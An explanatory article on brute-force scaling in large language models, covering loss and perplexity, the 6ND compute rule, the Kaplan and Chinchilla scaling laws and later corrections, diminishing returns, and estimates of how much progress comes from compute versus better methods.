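# Brute-force scaling in large language models and its costs in data, money and power

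## What is brute-force scaling, and why does it work?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Brute-force scaling means improving such a model by using more computing power, more text and more adjustable numbers inside the model, while keeping the training method the same. Since 2020 developers have increased all three many times over, and the models have kept improving.

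Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from the added inputs, because developers also changed their methods during the same years. But good measurements show that a bigger model trained on more text predicts text better, and developers can use a simple formula to forecast roughly how much better before they pay for the training. The general idea is older than the formula, and its best-known statement is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

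### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Its parameters, often many billions of numbers, determine what it computes from those tokens. The parameters start out random. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining, the first stage in making a model, repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens.

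Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains it through surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half means a surprisal of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth means 3 bits. Loss is the average surprisal over a long text. Most papers on scaling use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

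The surprisal of a text, in bits, is also the smallest size to which the text can be compressed using the model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

The link with compression suggests why more inputs help. Almost any regularity in a text helps predict it, whether in spelling, the dates of a war or the way a proof tends to continue. A model that has learned the common patterns can still lower its loss by learning rarer ones, but it needs parameters to store them and tokens in which they occur. This is only an intuition, and the rate at which more inputs help is known from experiment.

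### Where the compute goes

Developers use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In RL, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Inference is the use of the finished model, including any reasoning it produces before it answers.

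The standard unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. For pretraining there is a rule of thumb, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived by counting. (The lead author is the same Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI.) When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore

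C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Chinchilla, for example, the model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, its training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 18 years to do this.

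Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a detailed count of the computation for six models and found differences of at most 10%. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, but this is small when that length is well below twelve times the width of the model's internal layers. For a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model works on each token, N must count only the active parameters.

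Inference doesn't adjust the model's parameters, so each token takes only about 2 × N operations. A smaller model therefore takes less computation every time someone uses it, which affects how developers train models.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The models were transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models since. Loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as a shortage of one did not limit the gains from the others. This means that multiplying any one of them by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so using ten times the compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89.

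Kaplan and colleagues found that the arrangement of a model's parameters hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. If shape had mattered as much as size, simply making models larger would have been unlikely to succeed.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. It found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of data as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Developers acted on this. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

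Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, came to a different division after training more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, they concluded, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was their test. It used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where Gopher scored 60.0%. (So better proportions alone made the same compute go further.) They summed up their runs in a formula for loss:

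L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A writer may choose "big" or "large", for example, and no amount of knowledge is enough to predict which. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for having learned from a limited sample in a single pass. These two penalties make up the reducible loss. Each shrinks only when its own input grows, so with the model size fixed, even endless data leaves A/N^α unchanged.

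Earlier theory, for much simpler networks and for training algorithms in general, had suggested exponents of about one half. The measured exponents are lower, so performance improves more slowly with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future methods should try to raise them.

### What later work corrected

The advice from 2020 and 2022 conflicted, and for two years no one properly explained why. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing the older law and then changing one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs.

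The reproduction found that the best model size grew with compute with an exponent of 0.84 on one of its two datasets. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 before an adjustment brought it to 0.73. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer, which the 2020 study had left out, lowered the reproduction's exponent to 0.71. The original runs also began with a warmup, a phase in which the adjustments to the model gradually get larger. Small models had barely finished this phase when their compute budgets ran out, and shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Changing the schedule suspected of causing the discrepancy lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser, the algorithm that makes the adjustments, separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, the Chinchilla value.

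Pearce and Song (2024) reached a compatible answer, mostly through algebra, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They started from the Chinchilla formula, left out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) as the 2020 study had done, and considered only the small model sizes used in that study. The resulting exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. The table makes up a large share of the parameters in small models but a negligible share in large ones, so a rule that roughly described the small models misled developers about the large ones.

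The Chinchilla formula had faults of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants turned out to match the points poorly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had done much of the damage, and the fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values. The published error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected version is

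L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The new constants also imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Chinchilla's own ratio, whereas the old ones implied about 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

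Predictions far beyond the fitted runs are much less certain. For a budget of 10^26 FLOP or more, the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), Czech, Xu and colleagues found systematic biases in another of the three methods behind the original estimate, which fits parabolas to runs of equal compute. Newer formulas do somewhat better. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one large collection of runs, its error in extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, although the two errors were nearly equal for the farthest extrapolations.

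Developers also depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. A developer who expects many users will often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio calls for, accepting a somewhat higher loss for the same training compute because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

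### Why the returns diminish

When a developer divides each compute budget optimally, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with the exponent αβ/(α + β). The 2022 exponents give 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, or about 0.70, which is a 30% cut. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute. With the corrected exponents, the loss falls slightly faster, so tenfold compute cuts it by 34% and halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

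| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss left, exponents of 2022 | Reducible loss left, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 66% |
| 100 | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 19% |

Each row multiplies compute by ten and cuts the remaining reducible loss by 30%. To keep cutting the loss by 30% a year, a developer would have to increase compute exponentially, multiplying it by ten every year. The absolute gains would still shrink, and the fourth tenfold increase would remove only about a third as much loss as the first.

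The improvement looks even smaller as a share of total loss. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.974, of which 1.817 is irreducible and 0.157 reducible. A model with ten times the compute, about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would reach a loss of about 1.921, less than 3% lower.

Returns to RL seem to follow a similar curve. Microsoft AI's (2026) report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 describes an RL system built for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". On a log-linear curve, each equal gain requires multiplying the input by the same factor.

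An older analysis by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, translated such curves into money. Raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would have raised it to about 80%, and a trillion to only 90%. The projection showed the effect of spending more without finding better ways to use the models. CSET noted at the time that record pass rates were already above those figures because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models.

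### Why loss is not ability

Few people would pay just to lower a model's loss from 1.974 to 1.921. They want a model that can fix a program or answer a medical question, and loss only loosely predicts those abilities.

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of them easy to predict, so a tiny change in loss can hide a large change on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right. Loss can also fall while a particular skill gets worse. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied test collection and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, but it did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) observed that scaling is well established for loss and multiple-choice tests, but much less explored for tasks where the model has to produce the answer itself, such as solving mathematical problems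 or writing software.

Training after pretraining widens the gap between loss and ability. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, though he still considers it a good forecast of how strong a model will be after pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) measured the effect on 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It scored ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models whose pretrained versions had equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so loss is still quite informative. But it can fail completely as a guide to ability, as in Ivanov's example of a model that never outputs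 the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

The diminishing returns in the table above are returns in loss, which has a definite unit, unlike ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. The same series of models can therefore seem to improve faster and faster on one benchmark and level off on another. Whether the usefulness of models also grows more slowly is a separate question, and CSET allowed that a small improvement might be enough to unlock a valuable or dangerous capability.

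### Better methods and effective compute

Developers can also reach a lower loss with a better method. A new method's compute efficiency gain is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method therefore has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and should perform like a run four times its size with the old method. A developer who triples training compute and also adopts the new method raises effective compute twelvefold.

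Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, uses the same idea to estimate how much of the rise in capabilities came from better software. These gains can be large. The company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic put the run's compute at around half of GPT-3's, which makes it roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP if GPT-3's compute is estimated with the 6ND rule. The run's effective compute was about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount DeepSeek's method would need for the same result.

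In these terms, brute force means more training compute with a compute efficiency gain of exactly 1. Pure cases are rare outside scaling experiments. Chinchilla was close to the opposite, since it used the same compute as Gopher but changed the ratio of model size to training data, the optimiser and how text was split into tokens. Microsoft AI calls its pretraining "a simple scaling approach" and in the same sentence describes repeated improvements to the model's architecture and data. When a company's new model beats its old one, more compute and a better method have usually both contributed, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

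## How much of the progress does more compute explain?

Researchers can try to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods by comparing a large number of models. If newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same compute, something other than compute must have improved. Several groups have estimated compute's share, and their results differ widely. By one estimate, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, while others imply about half.

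These studies all measure compute and attribute the rest of the progress to methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra inputs cannot explain. An error in the compute figures therefore distorts the estimate for methods. That estimate also covers better training data, because most of the studies cannot separate the two.

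### The MIT study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. ("Secret sauce" is their name for techniques that one company has and others lack.) They recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and calculated its training compute with the 6ND rule. They then fitted the equation

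ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder.

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 2 at 88%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which raises a score from 50% to about 69%. The period term represents what all developers learned over time, the developer term represents lasting differences between companies, and the remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

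Mertens and colleagues convert these terms into compute. Given the same compute and developer, models from July 2024 to March 2025, the last period, scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from October 2022 to September 2023, the first. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, gives about 0.88. Shared progress had therefore cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10^0.88, or about 7.5.

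Differences between developers were often larger. By the same conversion, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied greatly among models from the same developer. After allowing for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

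Across all 809 models, compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores. The developer accounted for 14%, and 47% was unexplained. The figure of 80 to 90% applies to the best models, for which Mertens and colleagues divided the predicted score among the terms of the equation. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period in their data, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last.

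They also broke down the improvement from one model to the other by source. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, and contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies added 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3.

Repeating the analysis with a mathematics benchmark gave a larger shared gain, 11-fold, but compute still dominated at the frontier. The main analysis left out ten reasoning models because the data did not include the compute they use while answering. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. This limits how far the result applies to later models, most of which reason before they answer.

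### Why logarithms matter

A 5,000-fold rise in compute looks more than 600 times as important as a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency. But the log-odds rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so a tenfold increase adds the same amount whether it comes from more hardware or from better methods. The fair comparison is between the logarithms. For 5,000 the logarithm is 3.70 and for 7.5 it is 0.88, so compute's share is

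3.70 / (3.70 + 0.88) = 81%.

This calculation ignores the developer and remainder terms but agrees well with the headline result. It also makes it easy to check how much the answer depends on the models chosen.

Llama 2 70B was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, in March 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts frontier training runs of that time at about 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4 used that much, compute grew about 400-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compared with 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, and compute's share of the progress falls from 81% to 75%. Starting from Llama 2 70B sets the baseline well below the frontier, so some of the 5,000-fold growth is the gap between Meta and OpenAI in 2023.

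The end point is even less certain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the figure of 10^27.6 FLOP comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size and training data of undisclosed models. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain, and Kaplan has written that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. The −1.3 in the remainder is another reason to doubt the figure. Converted into compute, it means GPT-4.5 used its compute about 44 times less efficiently than Llama 2 70B did, each relative to what the equation predicts for its developer and period. That might be true, but the result would look the same if the compute estimate were too high. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated amount, compute's share of the progress since GPT-4 would be 65%.

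To address this worry, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The top late model was then DeepSeek V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute remained the largest contributor. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture of experts, with 671 billion parameters of which only about 37 billion work on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 10^25.8 FLOP only if N includes all 671 billion. With the active parameters alone it gives about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute's share is then about 41%. (The components published for this check also add up to 1.2 in log-odds, not to the stated total of 2.5.)

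Compute's estimated share also depends on the slope of the regression. When Mertens and colleagues ran a separate regression on the 61 larger models from the major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, while the last period added 0.80. Their conversion then gives a shared efficiency gain of about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold, which lowers compute's share to 68% even with the 5,000-fold growth in compute. Sixty-one models are too few to be conclusive, but they are closer to the frontier than most of the 809.

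The middles of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so a 7.5-fold gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is typical of the estimates in the next studies. The growth in compute is unusual. It was 5,000-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or about 200-fold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the long-run trend for the most compute-intensive models at about 5-fold a year. With that trend and the MIT study's own rate of shared progress, compute's share would be 56%.

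### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier period, 2012 to 2023, and measured loss instead of exam scores. They gathered about 230 evaluations of language models on standard collections of text and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula that multiplies the number of parameters and the amount of data each by a factor that grows exponentially with time. A model from 2020 could therefore behave as if it were larger and trained on more data than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters and amount of data.

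The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. Extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while compute grew roughly a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined increase. However, no two models in the data showed an efficiency gain near 22,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues warn against relying on the extrapolation.

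The researchers also calculated each factor's share of the progress with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the prediction. Compute accounted for about 60 to 95% of the progress, depending on which two models they compared. Its share was about 59% between a 2012 network and one from 2016, but about 93% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, because developers had begun to scale up much faster.

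Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned to measures of ability. They combined scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, though with different units. They then described each model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To estimate k without mixing in better methods, they compared models of different sizes made with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

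The weak point is the value of k. Estimating it from Llama 2 alone implies a gain of 4 times a year, and from Llama 3.1 alone about 20 times. With statistical error, the range extends from 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives only 2.7 times a year, which is probably too low. Larger models also tend to use better methods, so the steeper slope for compute includes some of the effect of those methods.

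On the new scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-4 scored 1.60. With k at 0.168, a rise of 0.49 needs about 18 times the compute, even with no improvement in methods. A 400-fold increase should have produced a rise of 1.0. Either GPT-4.5's training used compute inefficiently, or it used much less compute than the outside estimate, or extra compute helps less at that size. None of these explanations would strengthen the case for an 81% share.

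In the same data, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, so compute accounts for slightly less than half of the gain. Growth rates give almost the same answer. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, compute's share on a base-10 log scale is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.78), or 47%.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Gain in efficiency | Compute's share |
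|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | 5,000× | 7.5× | 81% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 400× | 7.5× | 75% |
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, slope for larger models | 5,000× | 51× | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3, active parameters | 4× | 7.5× | 41% |
| 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1,000,000× | 22,000× | 58% |
| One year, efficiency gain of 3× | 5× | 3× | 59% |
| One year, efficiency gain of 6× | 5× | 6× | 47% |
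| One year, efficiency gain of 10× | 5× | 10× | 41% |

The last row uses the best guess of Anson Ho, lead author of both studies, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). This guess covers all of training, including the stages after pretraining, and has an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year. The published estimates Ho surveyed range from 1.1 to 300.

Work on a different measure of ability also puts compute's share near half. The evaluator METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth of this horizon and, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), attributes 46% of it to algorithmic progress and the rest to compute. In that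 model, though, investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute would reduce the horizon's growth by more than compute's 54% share suggests.

### The problem of selection

Developers test methods in small experiments and choose how much compute to use for a full run based on what they find. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias estimates of algorithmic progress in either direction.

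If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, a statistical fit that measures only the amount of data attributes all of their models' advantage to it, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. But a company with superior methods may already be ahead with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for a larger one. Extra data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimate comes out too high. In Whitfill's simulation, with a true gain of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

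There is some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. Loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, but at only about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. If more data helps so little, more of the improvement must be attributed to the passage of time. Whitfill estimates from the ratio of the exponents that the growth rate may be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole 2.7-fold gain, only about 1.1-fold a year would remain. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. Ho nevertheless described the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

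The MIT study faces the same difficulty. Its developer terms remove lasting differences between companies but not the large differences among one company's own methods. If companies gave their biggest budgets to their best methods, the slope of 0.79 includes some of the benefit of those methods and overstates compute's share. If they used compute to make up for weaker methods, the slope understates it. The Rosetta Stone approach mostly avoids this problem when it estimates k, because it compares models built with the same recipe, but the resulting slope depends on twelve models from one company.

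Experiments avoid the problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers train a small model to a fixed loss on fixed data as fast as they can. Using the contest's records and earlier replications of GPT-2, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) calculates that efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. Including better data, and better use of it, raises this to about 2.2. The contest involves models of about 124 million parameters, some of its tricks work only at that size, and some methods help more as models grow. So 2.2 is a rough figure for small models and may be too low for the frontier. Still, it makes a rate as low as 1.1 look unlikely.

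### Catching up is a different question

The estimates above concern how the best models improve. Estimates of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimates that this compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025.

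For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index, the author listed every model that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement showed a fall of about 57-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

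One critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were responsible for the high figure. The critic thought both had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a great advance. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the objection.

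The underlying concern is still reasonable, because an inefficient first model can exaggerate the efficiency gains of later ones. GPT-5, for example, appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. As Ho and colleagues point out, a naive reading of this pair implies an efficiency gain of 5^12 a year, or more than 200 million times. Their own version of the catch-up method gave a median gain of about 10 times a year, with results ranging from 2 to 400 times for different capability levels. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found a similar problem in image recognition, where the choice between an easy and a difficult performance target changed the estimated pace by around a factor of ten.

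Still, catching up is likely to be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because a developer who follows can train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation, while the developer in front has no stronger model to learn from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Later models may also reason at length before they answer, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about an eleventh of the training compute, but it produced several times as many tokens on the same tests.

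The MIT study found a similar difference within its own data. Google's Flan UL2 passed a corrected MMLU-Pro score of 15% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Shared progress and company techniques contributed about equally to Minitron's reduction. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling that model into it, and the 10^21.4 FLOP excludes the larger model's training. More compute cannot explain any of this improvement, since compute fell while the score rose slightly.

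So compute can be the main driver of progress at the frontier while better methods greatly reduce the compute needed to match existing abilities each year. People confuse the two when they use the rate for one to answer a question about the other. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of 3 to 60 times a year for the fall in the compute a given capability requires. The low end comes from pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and the high end comes from catching up after 2023. The catch-up rate is the right measure for that paper's concern, which is whether someone could soon train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster, but it is misleading for the frontier. Setting a 60-fold gain against 5-fold growth in compute would reduce compute's share of progress to 28%, but much of the 60-fold gain comes from copying models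 that others had already trained.

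## Do better methods depend on more compute?

Dividing progress between compute and methods assumes that the two are separate. For that to be true, a better method has to save the same share of compute in small and large runs, and researchers have to be able to find it without using growing amounts of compute. There is evidence against both assumptions. The biggest inventions of the past decade seem to have saved far more compute in large runs than in small ones, and researchers use a lot of compute to learn which ideas work. Progress in methods would then slow if compute stopped growing, though researchers disagree about how much.

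### A shift or a steeper curve

When capability is plotted against the logarithm of training compute, each method appears as a rising line. In the simplest case, a new method's line runs parallel to the old one and to its left. The horizontal distance between the lines represents the compute efficiency gain, which is the same at every scale. If the new method needs a third of the compute to match the old one at 10^18 FLOP, it also needs a third at 10^25. Researchers call such a method scale-independent.

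The new line may also be steeper. The two lines can then lie close together, or even cross, in small runs and move apart as compute grows. The gain from such a scale-dependent method depends on the size of the run, so it can't be given as a single number.

Most of the estimates in the previous section assume parallel lines. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example of how this assumption can mislead. Suppose developers adopted a method with a steeper line in 2018, then invented nothing until 2025 but kept training larger models. If the method's advantage over its predecessor grew tenfold with scale, a study using the old method as its baseline would report a further tenfold gain in efficiency, or nearly 40% a year, due entirely to the larger models.

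### Rebuilding a decade of progress

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers swap one modern component for an older one and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3 nats.

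No single component made much difference to efficiency. Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. The optimiser AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as plain gradient descent, and a newer way of encoding the order of tokens improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44. Changing the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, to a newer one gave a factor of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%.

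Testing one component at a time also exaggerates how much each contributed. If the gains from the separate tests multiplied, reverting four components at once should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but it raised it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it.

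The largest change of the period was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in the passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4.

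The gap widened because the Transformers' curve was steeper. Their reducible loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.067 for the LSTMs, so ten times the compute cut it by about 19% for the Transformers and 14% for the LSTMs. (The Chinchilla formula implies a cut of 30%, but Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokeniser.) A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. Replacing those components therefore mostly shifted the curve, while switching from LSTMs to Transformers made it steeper.

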